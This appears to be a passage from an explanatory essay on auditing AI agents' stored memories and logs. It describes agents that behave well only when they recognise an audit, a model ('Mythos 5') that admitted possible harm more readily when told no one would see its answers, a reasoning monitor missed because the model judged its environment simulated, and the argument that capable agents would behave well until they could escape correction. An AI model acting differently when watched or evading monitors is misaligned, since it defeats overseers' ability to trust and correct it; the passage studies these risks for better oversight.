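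A secure log can prevent an agent from altering its records, but not from behaving well only while someone is checking. Many of the tests for slow errors rely on the agent's answers. If the agent recognised the questions as an audit and answered them carefully, every snapshot would look sound and a binary search through them would find no error. Reading the entries and comparing them with their sources is safer, because the stored text is the same whoever reads it. But a reader can still misjudge what the agent will do with an entry that looks harmless.

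Evidence is limited on how real these dangers are. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four incidents. But when researchers later questioned Mythos 5, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. An auditor would do well to combine several kinds of check, including at least one that uses only the actions and the outside records.

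Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no combination of such checks would be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent would behave well until it had a real chance to escape correction. Memory tools can't refute this, since they record what an agent stored and did in past situations, and the disagreement is about what it would do when it first had that chance.
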